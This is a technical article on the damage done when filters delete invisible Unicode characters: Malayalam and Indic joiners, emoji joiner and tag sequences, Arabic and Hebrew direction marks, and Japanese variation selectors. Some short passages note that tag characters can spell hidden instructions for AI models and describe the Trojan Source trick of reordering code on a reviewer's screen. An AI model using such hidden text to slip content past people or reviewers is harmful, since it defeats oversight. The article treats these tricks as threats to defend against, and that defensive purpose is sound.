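Deleting a ZWJ can change the meaning of a Malayalam word. The word അവൻ (*avan*, "he") ends in chillu n, which older text stores as na, virama and ZWJ. If a filter deletes the ZWJ, the word becomes അവന്, which ends in na with a visible virama. A visible virama can stand for a short neutral vowel, and അവന് is the normal spelling of *avanə*, "to him". In the middle of a word, the consonant may instead form a conjunct with the next letter. In Ganesan's constructed example, this turns *van-yavanika* ("big curtain") into *vanya-vanika* ("thick forest").

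The new letters avoid the problem, but people were slow to adopt them. Pournader and Johny (2013), in *Old and New Chillus in Malayalam and implications for Sinhala*, counted the old and new spellings of eleven common words in Google's collection of web pages. For each word, they excluded pages that contained both spellings and calculated the share of the rest that used the new one. The median was 12%, for *avan*, whose old spelling appeared on about seven times as many pages as the new one. The exception was the word for June, at 72%, probably because software generated many of the dates and because Malayalam Wikipedia, which contains many dates, had adopted the new letters.

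Those figures are nearly fourteen years old. Pournader and Johny expected the new spelling to spread, so its share is probably higher now. But they wrote that software would have to support both encodings "for eternity", since people copy and paste old text into new documents. Some influential Malayalam developers and writers were resisting the change. In hindsight, Pournader and Johny were not sure they would request the new letters again, and they advised against adding similar ones for Sinhala.

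Replacing the old sequences with the new letters would remove the ZWJ and keep the chillu, but a filter that did this automatically would sometimes convert a sequence wrongly. In old text, some writers used the sequence na, virama, ZWJ, rra (U+0D31) for chillu n beside rra, and others used it for a conjunct with one letter above the other. According to Pournader and Johny, the Unicode Standard also prohibits software from silently converting text into something that is not formally equivalent.

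"Eyewitness" can also be spelled with a chillu. Johny writes the *k* before *sākṣi* as chillu k (U+0D7F), which needs no ZWNJ and would survive a blanket filter. The Unicode Consortium describes chillu k as relatively rare in contemporary Malayalam, so most writers presumably use the spelling with ZWNJ.

### Which deletions do the most damage

The table sorts the uses of joiners by what a reader would notice after a filter deleted them.

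| Effect of deletion | Examples |
|---|---|
| Changes the word or misspells it | Marathi eyelash ra and Malayalam chillus written with ZWJ; Malayalam "eyewitness"; Sinhala *śrī*; Bengali ra with ya-phalaa; Tamil names and loanwords with ka and ssa, in fonts that use the conjunct |
| Changes only the preferred look | Most Devanagari half forms and visible viramas; Kannada full ra; older or newer styles of Malayalam conjunct; Sinhala touching letters |
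| Usually changes nothing visible | Bengali ya-phalaa after consonants other than ra; ZWNJ after a virama elsewhere in Tamil |

Some of the cases in the first row are worse than others. "Sri Lanka" looks wrong without its ZWJ, but a reader can probably still work out the name. Removing the ZWJ from "valleys" produces the correctly spelled word for "ocean", so neither a reader nor a spell-checker can spot the error from the word alone.

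In the second row, the writer loses some control over style. In Malayalam, for example, a spelling reform in the 1970s and 1980s simplified many letter shapes to make printing easier. Writers can put a ZWJ before the virama to request a traditional, connected conjunct, or a ZWNJ there to request a more open, reformed one, without changing the word. Bengali writers can similarly use joiners to choose between two ways of attaching some vowel signs, but they rarely need to because the font normally determines the form. The touching letters of Sinhala appear mainly in classical and Buddhist texts, so deleting their joiners would trouble an editor of those texts more than a newspaper reader.

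A few of these uses matter more in specialised writing. For example, a textbook may show a Devanagari half form on its own, which requires a ZWJ after the virama. Deleting the ZWJ leaves the full letter with a visible virama instead of the half form that the textbook is explaining.

Some joiners have no visible effect. Bengali needs ZWJ before the virama only when ya-phalaa follows ra, but the standard also permits it after other consonants so that a keyboard can produce the same sequence for all of them. Deleting these extra joiners changes the stored text but not how it is displayed.

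Tamil uses very few conjuncts, and its virama, a dot called *puḷḷi*, normally stays visible, so a ZWNJ after it is usually redundant. The main exception is ka followed by ssa, which traditionally forms a conjunct. Ganesan contrasts பக்ஷி (*pakshi*, "bird") with பக்‌ஷி, a Muslim name that needs a ZWNJ to keep the letters apart. English loanwords such as செக்‌ஷன் ("section") also need one.

Even this exception depends on the font. According to the Unicode Consortium, software now often displays ka and ssa with a visible *puḷḷi*, in which case the ZWNJ doesn't change how "bird" or the name looks. The consortium's security standard says that Tamil uses a joiner in one specific case, evidently this one. It warns that a general rule permitting joiners after viramas would let people create many Tamil names that look identical but contain different code points. A stricter rule could permit the one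 useful sequence and forbid the rest.

The Unicode Consortium and Ganesan disagreed about which joiners are necessary. The consortium's 2007 proposal for identifiers classed Devanagari half forms, Bengali ra with ya-phalaa and the Kannada forms as differences that did not affect meaning, or not enough to matter in names. It classed the old sequences for chillus and eyelash ra as superseded. In June 2007, Whistler wrote that ZWJ seemed to be required only in Sinhala. Ganesan replied that several hundred Indian words depend on a joiner for their meaning, and that email programs and web pages must not strip them.

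Ganesan lists only a few examples, one of them constructed, so the figure of several hundred is hard to assess. But the Marathi pairs are ordinary words, and they show that deleting ZWJ matters in Marathi as well as Sinhala. The consortium's classification made more sense for identifiers, its original purpose, than it does for filters. Someone choosing a new identifier can avoid ZWJ by using the newer Malayalam letters, but a filter has to process existing text, including pages from before 2008.

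## Joiners, variation selectors and tags in emoji

Many emoji look like one picture but consist of several code points. Unicode has no single code point for the flag of England or a woman health worker, so a phone stores each as a sequence of characters, some of them invisible. Its font draws the sequence as one image. If a filter deletes the invisible characters, the reader sees separate parts or a different picture.

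Sequences allow new emoji without new characters. *10 Years of Emoji Gender Sequences* (Broni, 2026), an article on the reference site Emojipedia, reports that the 2016 release added hundreds of emoji without any new code points. Most of them specified the gender of a person emoji already in the set.

### Five emoji taken apart

| Emoji | Code points in order | Visible parts |
|---|---|---|
| 👨‍👩‍👧‍👦 Family | U+1F468 U+200D U+1F469 U+200D U+1F467 U+200D U+1F466 | Man, woman, girl, boy |
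| 👩‍⚕️ Woman health worker | U+1F469 U+200D U+2695 U+FE0F | Woman, medical symbol |
| 🏳️‍🌈 Rainbow flag | U+1F3F3 U+FE0F U+200D U+1F308 | White flag, rainbow |
| 1️⃣ Keycap 1 | U+0031 U+FE0F U+20E3 | Digit 1, outline of a key |
| 🏴󠁧󠁢󠁥󠁮󠁧󠁿 Flag of England | U+1F3F4 U+E0067 U+E0062 U+E0065 U+E006E U+E0067 U+E007F | Black flag |

A ZWJ (U+200D) connects the visible parts of the family, health worker and rainbow flag emoji. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026), the technical standard for emoji, specifies that the ZWJ here indicates that software should show a single glyph if one is available. The variation selector U+FE0F indicates that the character before it should appear in its colourful version. The medical symbol needs this selector because it is a plain sign by default.

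The keycap has no ZWJ. Its last character, U+20E3, is visible and draws the outline of a key around the digit.

The emoji for the flag of England is a black flag followed by five tag characters that spell "gbeng", the code for England within Great Britain, and a sixth, U+E007F, that marks the end. Each tag letter has the code point of the ordinary letter plus E0000 in base sixteen, so "g", U+0067, becomes U+E0067. Every printable ASCII character has a tag character, so attackers can spell whole instructions with them. Flag codes use only the digits and lower-case letters.

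Some emoji made of several code points contain no invisible characters, so a filter that strips every invisible character leaves them intact. The flag of Canada is a pair of special letters, C and A, that software displays as a flag. A skin tone is also a visible character, and it appears as a colour swatch if the font cannot apply it to the person before it.

The next table shows what remains of each emoji after a filter deletes one kind of invisible character.

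| Emoji | ZWJ deleted | U+FE0F deleted | Tag characters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Four separate people | No change | No change |
| Woman health worker | A woman beside a medical symbol | The same picture, or a woman beside a plain symbol | No change |
| Rainbow flag | A white flag beside a rainbow | The same picture, or a flag beside a rainbow | No change |
| Keycap 1 | No change | Often a plain 1 in a plain outline | No change |
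| Flag of England | No change | No change | A black flag |

A filter that deletes all three kinds of character turns the health worker emoji into a woman beside a plain-text medical symbol, and the rainbow flag into a rainbow beside a white flag that may also appear in plain-text style.

Deleting U+FE0F has less predictable results than deleting ZWJ. The Unicode Consortium calls a sequence fully qualified if every part that needs a selector has one. Keyboards should produce only fully qualified ZWJ sequences. Other software may treat incomplete sequences like fully qualified ones, but does not have to. After the deletion, one phone may therefore still show a health worker while another shows a woman and a symbol. A 2018 document from the Unicode Consortium explains that its emoji test file also lists the incomplete forms, so developers can recognise them easily.

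### Why the leftovers usually make sense

A phone that has no picture for a ZWJ sequence ignores the ZWJ and shows the separate emoji. With an older font, for example, the family emoji appears as four people, possibly with gaps between them, according to cloudstreet-dev's online guide to Unicode. Because this happens often, the Unicode Consortium wants developers to define and support a ZWJ sequence only if its separate parts would also make sense to the recipient.

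That rule limits the damage from filters, since deleting a ZWJ produces roughly what an older phone would show. But the older phone leaves the ZWJ in the text, so if its owner forwards the message to someone with a newer phone, that person sees the family as intended. After a filter deletes the ZWJ, no later recipient can see the intended family emoji.

Deleting the ZWJs also changes how the text behaves in an editor. Software should treat a whole emoji sequence as one unit, so the cursor moves past a family in a single step and a line cannot break inside it. Without the ZWJs, the family is four independent characters, so a line can break between the parents and the children, and pressing backspace removes only the boy.

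On a phone that lacks the combined picture, a reader cannot tell whether the sender typed a sequence or several separate emoji. The consortium suggests that software could draw the ZWJ as a narrow visible link between the parts. Software cannot do this if a filter has deleted the ZWJ.

### Plain and colourful versions of a symbol

Many symbols have both a text presentation and an emoji presentation. The text presentation is a simple shape in the colour of the surrounding text, while the emoji presentation has its own colours, usually several. A writer can request the text presentation with U+FE0E and the emoji presentation with U+FE0F. For example, the pencil (U+270F) followed by U+FE0E is ✏︎, and followed by U+FE0F it is ✏️.

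Without a selector, a symbol's style depends on the symbol and where it appears. Unicode's data gives every emoji character a default style, but software may follow local custom instead. The Unicode Consortium describes the typical behaviour as follows.

| Setting | Text-default symbol, no selector | Emoji-default symbol, no selector |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or technical documents | Plain | Plain |
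| Web pages | Plain | Colourful |
| Texting and chat | Colourful | Colourful |

Deleting U+FE0F from a pencil therefore changes it on a web page but usually not in a chat. If U+FE0E is deleted instead, a pencil that the writer wanted plain stays plain on a web page but becomes colourful in a chat.

Deleting U+FE0F most affects symbols that appear in a plain style by default. Many of them were in Unicode before emoji were, and the consortium later gave them a second, colourful style. The pencil dates from the first version of the standard in 1991. The heart (U+2764), the female and male signs, several arrows and the skull and crossbones also need the selector to appear in colour. The smiling face with sunglasses, 😎, came from Japanese phones and is colourful by default, so it doesn't need U+FE0F and removing the selector doesn't affect it.

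A change of style can occasionally change the tone. For example, the heart is red with U+FE0F, but without it a web page may draw the heart in the text colour, usually black, and a reader could mistake it for the separate black heart emoji.

U+FE0E can also matter in source code. Some programming languages use symbols in their syntax, and a few of those symbols appear in colour by default. The consortium notes that a programmer can add U+FE0E to show that such a symbol is syntax and not an emoji.

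Restoring deleted selectors automatically is risky. The consortium advises against adding either selector to existing text unless the user explicitly asks for it, because the selector records what the writer chose when typing. A wrong guess could also break a ZWJ sequence, because a U+FE0E after any part of the sequence stops it from displaying as a single picture.

Harmless software can leave a variation selector where it has no function. The circled capital Ⓜ️ is U+24C2 followed by U+FE0F. If a program converts the text to lower case, the letter becomes ⓜ (U+24DC), but the selector remains after it. Unicode's data does not list that combination, so the selector has no effect. A security tool that treats every unlisted selector as an attack would raise a false alarm here, although deleting the selector would not change what the reader sees.

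### The recommended list

People can join emoji with ZWJ in any combination, but most combinations have no picture of their own. The Unicode Consortium therefore publishes a set of emoji "recommended for general interchange" (RGI). It contains the single characters and sequences that the consortium intends phones, computers and websites to support widely.

Emojipedia's *What's New In Unicode 17.0* counted 3,953 recommended emoji in September 2025. Version 18.0 added 19 more in September 2026 (Broni, 2026, *What's New In Unicode 18.0*), bringing the total to 3,972. Emojipedia's *What's New On World Emoji Day 2026* (2026) had given the same total in July, on the assumption that the consortium would approve all 19 candidates.

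Only three of the 3,972 emoji are tag sequences: the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. There are far more ZWJ sequences, including most of the hundreds of emoji added in 2016. Another 108 specify which way a person or object faces, and four specify a colour, according to the Unicode Consortium. ZWJ sequences have their own data file, emoji-zwj-sequences.txt. The Unicode Consortium's *Emoji Recently Added, v18.0* tells developers to rely on the data files instead of the illustrated charts.

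The list has grown unevenly. Emojipedia's *Emoji Statistics* listed 3,790 emoji in September 2024, so version 17.0 added 163, more than eight times as many as version 18.0. Broni (2026) reports in *Draft Emoji List for 2027/2028 Unveiled* that the first draft for version 19.0 has only five candidates.

A filter with an outdated copy of the list damages new emoji only if they contain invisible characters. Version 17.0 introduced a ballet dancer, a person joined to a pair of ballet shoes, and a filter that accepted only the 2024 list would separate the two. The additions in version 18.0 avoid this problem because they contain no ZWJ or tags. Nine are single characters, such as a pickle and a lighthouse, and ten are skin-tone versions of two thumb gestures.

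Sequences outside the list can still be valid. A black flag followed by tags spelling "usca" is a valid code for the flag of California, and "caon" is valid for Ontario. Normandy and the canton of Zürich also have valid codes. The consortium recommends none of these flags for general use, but any company may support them.

The same is true of ZWJ sequences. According to UnicodeFYI's *Emoji ZWJ Sequence*, a company can add its own combination, which appears as one picture on its own platform and as separate emoji everywhere else. The consortium also expects some unlisted sequences. For example, if every company draws a vehicle facing left, the list may contain only the version that faces right, but companies may also accept a sequence that explicitly specifies left. A filter that checks sequences against the list must therefore either break some valid emoji or accept some sequences that are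 not on it.

Tag sequences have stricter limits. A sequence may contain at most 32 code points, its visible base must be a black flag, and its tags must spell a recognised region code. A man emoji followed by tags for "usca" has the right general form but is invalid. To reduce the risk of spoofing, the Unicode Consortium recommends that software mark an invalid sequence with a symbol for a missing emoji. Software that does not support tags shows the man and hides the tags.

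### Cosmetic damage and lost meaning

Blanket stripping does the most damage to the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because only the tag characters distinguish them. If someone reports a football score using the flags of England and Scotland, the filtered message contains two black flags, and neither a person nor a language model can tell from them who won. Some systems without tag support also display two black flags, but they keep the code points, so a model reading the original text would still receive the tags that identify the countries.

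Deleting ZWJ usually leaves better clues to the original emoji. Most readers can still recognise the rainbow flag from a white flag beside a rainbow, and the pirate flag from a black flag beside a skull and crossbones. Professions can be more ambiguous. The woman astronaut is a woman joined to a rocket, and the separate pictures could also mean that a woman watched a launch.

A filter that deletes zero-width joiners splits each family emoji into separate people. If a parent with one child stands next to a couple with two children, the reader sees a row of six people and has to guess where one family ends. Deleting the joiners can also add detail that the original picture lacked. The Unicode Consortium encourages companies to draw families as generic silhouettes, even when the underlying sequence specifies a man, a woman, a girl and a boy. On a phone that does this, the unfiltered message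 shows a silhouette, while the filtered one shows four people with explicit genders.

When a filter removes the ZWJ from an emoji of one person, the gender usually stays readable. The woman running emoji is a runner, a ZWJ and a female sign, so the filter leaves a runner beside ♀, which looks odd but which most readers will understand. If a second clean-up step removes the stray sign, the gender is lost, and the recipient sees whichever runner their phone draws by default. When no gender was specified, most companies used to draw the detective as a man and the person getting a haircut as a woman, but they disagreed about the police officer.

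Removing the joiner also splits emoji that use it to set colour or direction. A black cat becomes a cat beside a black square, and a runner facing right becomes an ordinary runner, who may face left, beside an arrow pointing right. The change in direction can spoil a joke or a story, such as the Unicode Consortium's example of a swimmer escaping from a crocodile.

Deleting U+FE0F mostly changes an emoji's appearance, and readers can still recognize a plain pencil or a 1 in a plain outline. But software that compares text exactly will treat the strings with and without U+FE0F as different, which matters more where an emoji is part of a name that must be unique, as in some domain and blockchain names.

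## Direction marks in Arabic and Hebrew text

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right. Display software can usually order a mixed line correctly from the letters alone. When it can't, a writer can add an invisible direction mark to correct the order. If a filter deletes the mark, the letters stay the same, but a plus sign, a name or part of a date may move elsewhere on the line.

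### How software orders a mixed line

A file stores text in the order people read it, which Unicode calls logical order. The first letter of a Hebrew word comes first in the file but appears at the right end of the word on screen. Rendering software works out the screen order with the Bidirectional Algorithm, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) publishes as part of the standard. The algorithm handles each paragraph separately and changes only the display.

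It relies on a property that Unicode assigns to every character, the bidirectional type. The types fall into three main groups.

| Group | Examples | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Latin, Hebrew and Arabic letters; the three direction marks | Always their own |
| Weak | Most digits; plus and minus signs, commas, full stops | Digits in a number run left to right, but the number's place on the line depends on the text before it |
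| Neutral | Spaces, quotation marks, exclamation marks | Taken from their surroundings |

Each paragraph also has an overall direction. If the application doesn't set it, the algorithm takes it from the first strong character, so a Hebrew paragraph that begins with an English word is treated as left-to-right.

A neutral character takes the direction of the surrounding text if both sides agree, and the direction of the paragraph if they don't. A plus sign or a full stop can count as part of a number between two digits, but elsewhere the algorithm treats it as neutral. Most mistakes occur at the edge of a foreign phrase, where a neutral character has Hebrew on one side and English on the other.

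In the examples below, capitals stand for right-to-left letters and lower case for left-to-right letters, following the consortium's convention for readers who don't know the scripts. The Hebrew for "water" is `WATER` in the file and `RETAW` on the screen.

### "C++" at the end of a Hebrew sentence

Suppose someone writes "I learn C++." in Hebrew but leaves "C++" in Latin letters. The file contains `I LEARN c++.`, and the paragraph is right-to-left because its first strong character is Hebrew. The table shows each character's direction, first as typed and then with a left-to-right mark (LRM) after the second plus sign.

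| Character | Type | Direction without LRM | Direction with LRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew letters | Strong | Right-to-left | Right-to-left |
| c | Strong | Left-to-right | Left-to-right |
| Both plus signs | Weak, treated as neutral | Right-to-left | Left-to-right |
| LRM | Strong | Absent | Left-to-right |
| Full stop | Weak, treated as neutral | Right-to-left | Right-to-left |

Without the mark, the plus signs have a Latin letter on one side and the end of the paragraph on the other. The two sides have different directions, so the plus signs take the paragraph's direction and move to the left of the "c". With the mark, they have left-to-right characters on both sides and stay to the right of the "c".

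| In the file | On the screen |
|---|---|
| `I LEARN c++.` | `.++c NRAEL I` |
| `I LEARN c++[LRM].` | `.c++ NRAEL I` |
| `I LEARN c++.[LRM]` | `c++. NRAEL I` |

The last row shows why the position of the mark matters. If the writer puts it after the full stop, the full stop also becomes left-to-right and ends up in the middle of the sentence.

### Punctuation, lists and the start of a line

The same thing happens to a Hebrew phrase inside an English sentence. The Unicode Consortium gives the example `he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.`, where capitals stand for Hebrew letters. The exclamation mark has Hebrew before it and English after it, so it takes the direction of the English paragraph. The screen shows `"RETAW DEEN I!"`, and a Hebrew reader, reading from the right, sees the exclamation mark before the first word. A right-to-left mark (RLM) after the exclamation mark moves it to the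 left, where the quotation ends.

In a list, a missing mark can change which item comes first. W3C's *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text* describes an English sentence that names Egypt, Bahrain and Kuwait in Arabic, in that order. The comma between the first two names has Arabic on both sides, so the algorithm treats the names and the comma as one Arabic phrase and displays Bahrain to the left of Egypt. An LRM after "Egypt" separates them. Without it, an English reader matching the names to an earlier list of capitals would pair two of them wrongly and see no sign of an error.

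Software that joins short pieces of text can make words appear in the wrong piece. The consortium gives the example of a row of links at the bottom of a web page, including "advertising programs" and "business solutions", with a hyphen between them. If a translator puts the page into Hebrew but leaves "programs" and "business" in English, those two words swap places around the hyphen, so the links seem to read "advertising business" and "programs solutions". Adding an RLM to each separator fixes the order.

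These marks normally affect only the neutral characters and numbers near them. But when software detects a paragraph's direction from its first strong character, a mark at the start sets the direction of the whole paragraph. The Hebrew sentence `java IS HARD.` appears as `java DRAH SI.` by default and as `.DRAH SI java` with an RLM in front, so deleting the RLM rearranges the whole line.

### Dates, phone numbers and the Arabic letter mark

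RLM and the Arabic letter mark (ALM) are both invisible right-to-left characters, but they affect the numbers after them differently. r12a's *arb details*, a set of notes on Arabic characters, compares how the hyphenated number `12-34-5678` displays in different settings.

| Before the number | On the screen, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Hebrew letters | 12-34-5678 |
| Arabic letters | 5678-34-12 |
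| Nothing, with the number alone on a line | 12-34-5678 |
| ALM, with the number alone on a line | 5678-34-12 |
| RLM, with the number alone on a line | 12-34-5678 |

After Hebrew letters, a hyphen between two digits counts as part of the number, so the whole sequence runs left to right. After Arabic letters, the algorithm reclassifies the digits as Arabic numbers and the hyphens become neutral. The groups then run from right to left, while the digits inside each group keep their order.

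An Arabic reader expects the groups of digits in right-to-left order. When the number stands alone in a table cell or form field, no Arabic letter comes before it to produce that order, so ALM serves as an invisible one. RLM cannot replace ALM because the algorithm treats RLM like a Hebrew letter. Numbers written in the digits used in Egypt and Iraq do not need the mark because those digits already count as Arabic numbers.

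Unicode originally had only LRM and RLM. In *Proposal to encode the Arabic Letter Mark (ALM)*, Allouche and Mohie (2011) asked for a third mark, using the date 14-6-2011 as an example. On its own, the date is displayed as 14-6-2011. With an ALM in front, it is displayed as 2011-6-14, so someone reading from right to left sees the day first.

If a filter deletes the ALM from a date, a four-digit year still makes the order easy to work out, but a short date such as `03-04-11`, for 3 April 2011, can be misread. With the ALM, it appears as 11-04-03, and an Arabic reader starts from the right with the 3. Without it, the reader starts with the 11 and may take the date for 11 April 2003. A range such as 5-10 can likewise be read as "10 to 5".

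Persian uses Arabic letters but keeps number sequences such as 12-34-5678 in left-to-right order, according to r12a. The Unicode bidirectional algorithm doesn't account for language, so it reorders these sequences after Persian letters as it would after Arabic ones. Persian writers have to prevent this by putting a direction character such as RLM before the number. If a filter removes that character from before a phone number, 12-34-5678 appears as 5678-34-12, and someone who copies it by hand will dial the wrong number.

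A slash between two digits counts as part of the number even after Arabic letters, so a date such as 14/6/2011 runs left to right. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed addition of AL MARK and LEVEL DIRECTION MARK* explains that an RLM before each slash forces the opposite order. That order applies even in an English paragraph, where the writer may not want it. The consortium considered another mark that would adapt to the direction of the surrounding text, but Unicode still has only three direction marks.

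### Embeddings, overrides and isolates

Unicode's stateful direction controls work in pairs to set the direction of a whole phrase, which a single mark cannot do. They are meant for phrases in one direction that contain words in the other, as when a Hebrew book title in an English sentence includes "Java".

| Control | Effect on the text inside | Closing character |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Sets the overall direction, but the text can still affect its surroundings | PDF, U+202C |
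| Override | Forces every character into one direction, including letters | PDF, U+202C |
| Isolate | Sets the overall direction and keeps the text from affecting its surroundings | PDI, U+2069 |

Overrides have few ordinary uses. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of part numbers that mix Hebrew letters, English letters and digits, but advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible for security reasons.

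The Unicode Consortium also encourages writers to use isolates instead of embeddings in new documents. An embedding affects the surrounding text roughly as a strong character would, whereas an isolate acts like a neutral one. The consortium's example is the title `AN INTRODUCTION TO java` followed by a price.

| Around the title | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Isolate | `it is called "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA" - $19.95 in hardcover.` |
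| Embedding | `it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover.` |
| Nothing | `it is called "OT NOITCUDORTNI NA java" - $19.95 in hardcover.` |

With the embedding, the price joins the Hebrew before it and moves to the far side of the title. If a filter deletes the isolate, leaving no controls, the price is in the correct place but the title is out of order. A Hebrew reader starts from the right and reads "Java an introduction to".

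Before Unicode added isolates in 2013, according to Terminal WG's *RTL and BiDi text handling in general*, people commonly put an LRM or RLM after each embedding to stop it from affecting the text that followed. The Unicode Consortium left the behaviour of embeddings unchanged because existing documents depended on it. A filter that kept embeddings but deleted the marks would change how some of those older documents display.

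### How isolates get into ordinary messages

Many isolates come from software rather than a keyboard. A notification template typically has gaps for a name and a number, and its developer cannot know whether a user's name will be in Hebrew or English. The Unicode Consortium recommends placing a first-strong isolate (FSI, U+2068) before the inserted text and a PDI after it. FSI takes the direction of the first strong character inside it, so the program does not have to examine the name. This direction is occasionally wrong, for example when a Hebrew company name begins with an English word.

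For example, an English application might insert the Hebrew name Dana into a template to produce `DANA - 3 messages`. The table shows what happens if a filter removes one or both of the invisible characters around the name.

| Left in the file | On the screen |
|---|---|
| FSI and PDI | `ANAD - 3 messages` |
| Neither | `3 - ANAD messages` |
| FSI only | `messages 3 - ANAD` |

Without the isolate, the 3 is displayed as part of the Hebrew text and appears in front of the name. If the filter deletes only the closing PDI, the isolate extends to the end of the line and reverses the order of everything in it. Removing one control of a pair can therefore do more damage than removing both, so a well-designed filter would check that the controls are balanced. An unclosed control can also reorder text that someone else wrote, which is why Unicode's rule for display names in email permits the three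 marks but no stateful controls.

The consortium advises against wrapping text in isolates when a program knows that the text contains nothing in the opposite direction. Repeated wrapping adds bulk and can exceed the limit of 125 levels of nesting, after which the innermost isolates stop working. Even so, text copied from an application may contain many isolates that its user never saw, so their presence alone is weak evidence of an attack.

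### What deletion changes for a model and for a reader

A language model receives the characters in stored order. The Unicode Consortium specifies that direction characters affect only display, and that software should ignore them when it compares text, finds word boundaries or interprets numbers. After a filter deletes them, `I LEARN c++.` still has the same letters and plus signs in the same order. A model that answers an English question about a Hebrew contract should lose almost nothing. Deleting a ZWNJ from Persian text, however, can turn one stored word into another.

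Removing direction marks causes harm when the filtered text is displayed. If an assistant corrects the spelling in an Arabic price list and saves the file, or quotes a customer's phone number in a reply, the reader can see dates, numbers or punctuation in the wrong order even though the stored text is right. The model may not detect the problem because nothing in its input looks wrong. For such tasks, it is safest to filter a copy for the model and keep the original for display, although this does not help if the model has to write the new version itself.

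The damage from removing direction marks also depends on the format. A web page can set direction with HTML attributes, which W3C prefers to invisible characters where possible and which survive a filter that removes only characters. W3C lists places where writers can't use markup inside the text, including page titles, link tooltips, subtitle files and CSV tables. In one of its examples, a document's Persian title ends in "(FAQ)", and without an isolate the tooltip shows those letters at the wrong end.

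Converting a web page to plain text can cause the same loss before any filter runs. The consortium wants converters to replace direction attributes with the equivalent invisible characters, but acknowledges that most programs do not. A developer who finds scrambled Arabic in an assistant's output should therefore check the conversion step as well as the filter.

### Trojan Source and the case against a ban

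Direction controls pose a particular risk in source code. In the Trojan Source attack, which researchers published in 2021, someone contributes code with stateful controls, usually inside comments or quoted text, where a compiler accepts almost any character. The controls rearrange the line on a reviewer's screen, so that working code can look like part of a comment, or a comment can look like a safety check. The compiler reads the characters in their stored order, so it builds a different program from the one the reviewer approved.

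The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), its standard for program text, shows that simple marks can mislead readers too. In one example, a line of Rust shifts a number eight bits to the left but appears to shift it to the right, because the programmer put right-to-left marks around the `<<` operator and the display mirrored it. Banning only the stateful controls would not prevent this.

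But the standard rejects a ban, partly because code can mislead without any invisible characters. Its example is a loop in Ada over a range of Hebrew letters. The file contains tav, the last letter of the alphabet, then two dots, then alef, the first letter. The dots have Hebrew on both sides, so the algorithm displays the range from right to left. A programmer who reads code from left to right sees a loop from alef to tav. The real range goes from tav to alef, which Ada treats as empty, so the loop never runs. Deleting invisible characters would not change this line, because it contains none.

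An ordinary comparison can have the same problem. If a variable has a Hebrew name, the line `x + NAME == 1` appears on the screen as `x + 1 == EMAN`. The program adds the variable to x and compares the result with 1, but a reader sees a comparison between x + 1 and the variable. An LRM after the Hebrew name fixes this by returning the rest of the line to left-to-right order, so a ban on LRMs would leave the display misleading.

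The Unicode Consortium instead asks editors to display code according to its structure, so that a name, number or comment can contain right-to-left text without changing the order of the code around it. Microsoft's Visual Studio and, since version 1.66, Visual Studio Code largely do this. The Consortium also asks programming languages to permit direction marks between the parts of a statement, as Rust and Ada 2012 do, so that tools can correct the order in which code appears in email, terminals and other places that show it as plain text.

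A tool can make the repair automatically. It first removes any LRM or RLM between parts of the code, then inserts an LRM after each part that could end in right-to-left text. In comments, it adds an FSI where the text may start from the right and closes any control that would otherwise affect the code after the comment. If it cannot fix a line without changing what the program does, it reports an error. Maintainers who worry about spoofing can require every contribution to go through this tool. It would restore the operator's true appearance in the Rust example and add the missing LRM to the comparison.

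A model that reviews code reads the stored order, as the compiler does, so the reversed display does not mislead it in the same way as a human reviewer. Stripping the controls first may even make the review worse, because the text then contains no sign that the human reviewer's screen shows a different order. For a security review, it would be more useful to keep the controls, or replace them with visible labels, so that the model can report them.

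## Variation selectors for Chinese characters and for Mongolian

The last 240 of Unicode's 256 general variation selectors (U+E0100 to U+E01EF) each select a specific written form of a Chinese character. Japanese writers need them mainly for the names of people and places. If a filter deletes one, the same character appears in the font's default form. The text stays readable, but a name may no longer match the official record.

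### Why one code point covers several forms

Japanese and Korean writers adopted Chinese characters (*kanji* in Japanese), and over the centuries scribes, printers and governments shaped them in slightly different ways. One version might have a longer stroke than another, or a hook at the end of a stroke. Unicode normally gives such versions a single code point, a policy called Han unification. If every version had its own code point, a search for a word would miss copies typed in another version.

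Bigger differences do get separate code points. The surname Watanabe, for example, can end in 辺 (U+8FBA), 邊 (U+908A) or 邉 (U+9089).

In ordinary text, the font determines which form of a character readers see, and few of them notice. In names, however, custom or an official record may call for one particular form. In its rules for registering forms, the Unicode Consortium (2026) uses a Japanese sentence about a Ms Ashida from the town of Ashiya. Both names begin with 芦 (U+82A6, "reed"). Any of six forms would do in her surname, but people customarily write the town's name with an older one. Changing the font would change both names, so the writer needs a way to specify the form in the town's name alone.

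Japan's rules on given names also depend on small differences in character shape. In *日本の人名用漢字と漢字コードの齟齬* ("Mismatches between Japan's name kanji and kanji codes"), Yasuoka and Yasuoka explain that parents may choose from 2,136 everyday kanji and 863 others, of which 212 are permitted alternative forms. The rules distinguish the old and new shapes of the common "altar" radical but allow only one shape of the "grass" radical. Municipal offices store the names in different character sets, depending on their software.

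### How a selector picks a form

A writer requests a particular form of a Chinese character by putting a variation selector straight after it, which makes the pair an ideographic variation sequence. The selector has no meaning of its own. For example, U+E0100 may affect the left half of one character and the right half of another. Software therefore has to look up the whole pair.

Fonts store each pair of character and variation selector in a format 14 table, within the part of the font file that matches code points to glyphs. For each pair, the table either gives a special glyph or indicates that the character's default glyph is correct. If the font doesn't list the pair, software draws the default glyph, so the reader sees the same thing whether or not a filter removes the selector.

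Font support began to spread about fifteen years ago. 狩野 and 小澤 (2011), in *IVSのイワタ書体への実装と、相互運用性上の課題について*, describe how the Japanese font company Iwata added support for the sequences to 26 fonts that went on sale in February 2011. They believed no other major font company had yet done so in fonts sold separately. Fontke's *The Missing Link*, a reposted article from about 2016, counts hundreds of fonts that support the sequences registered by Adobe.

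### The Ideographic Variation Database

The Unicode Consortium's *Ideographic Variation Database* lists every registered sequence. Its latest version came out on 3 August 2026. An organisation registering forms describes its collection and then answers public comments during a review of at least 90 days. It must also promise that anyone can use the sequences for free. The registrar, Ken Lunde, then assigns a selector to each form. The assignment is permanent, so later versions cannot change what an old document means.

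| Collection | Sequences | Latest registration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe-Japan1 | 14,684 | 2022 | Forms in Adobe's Japanese glyph set |
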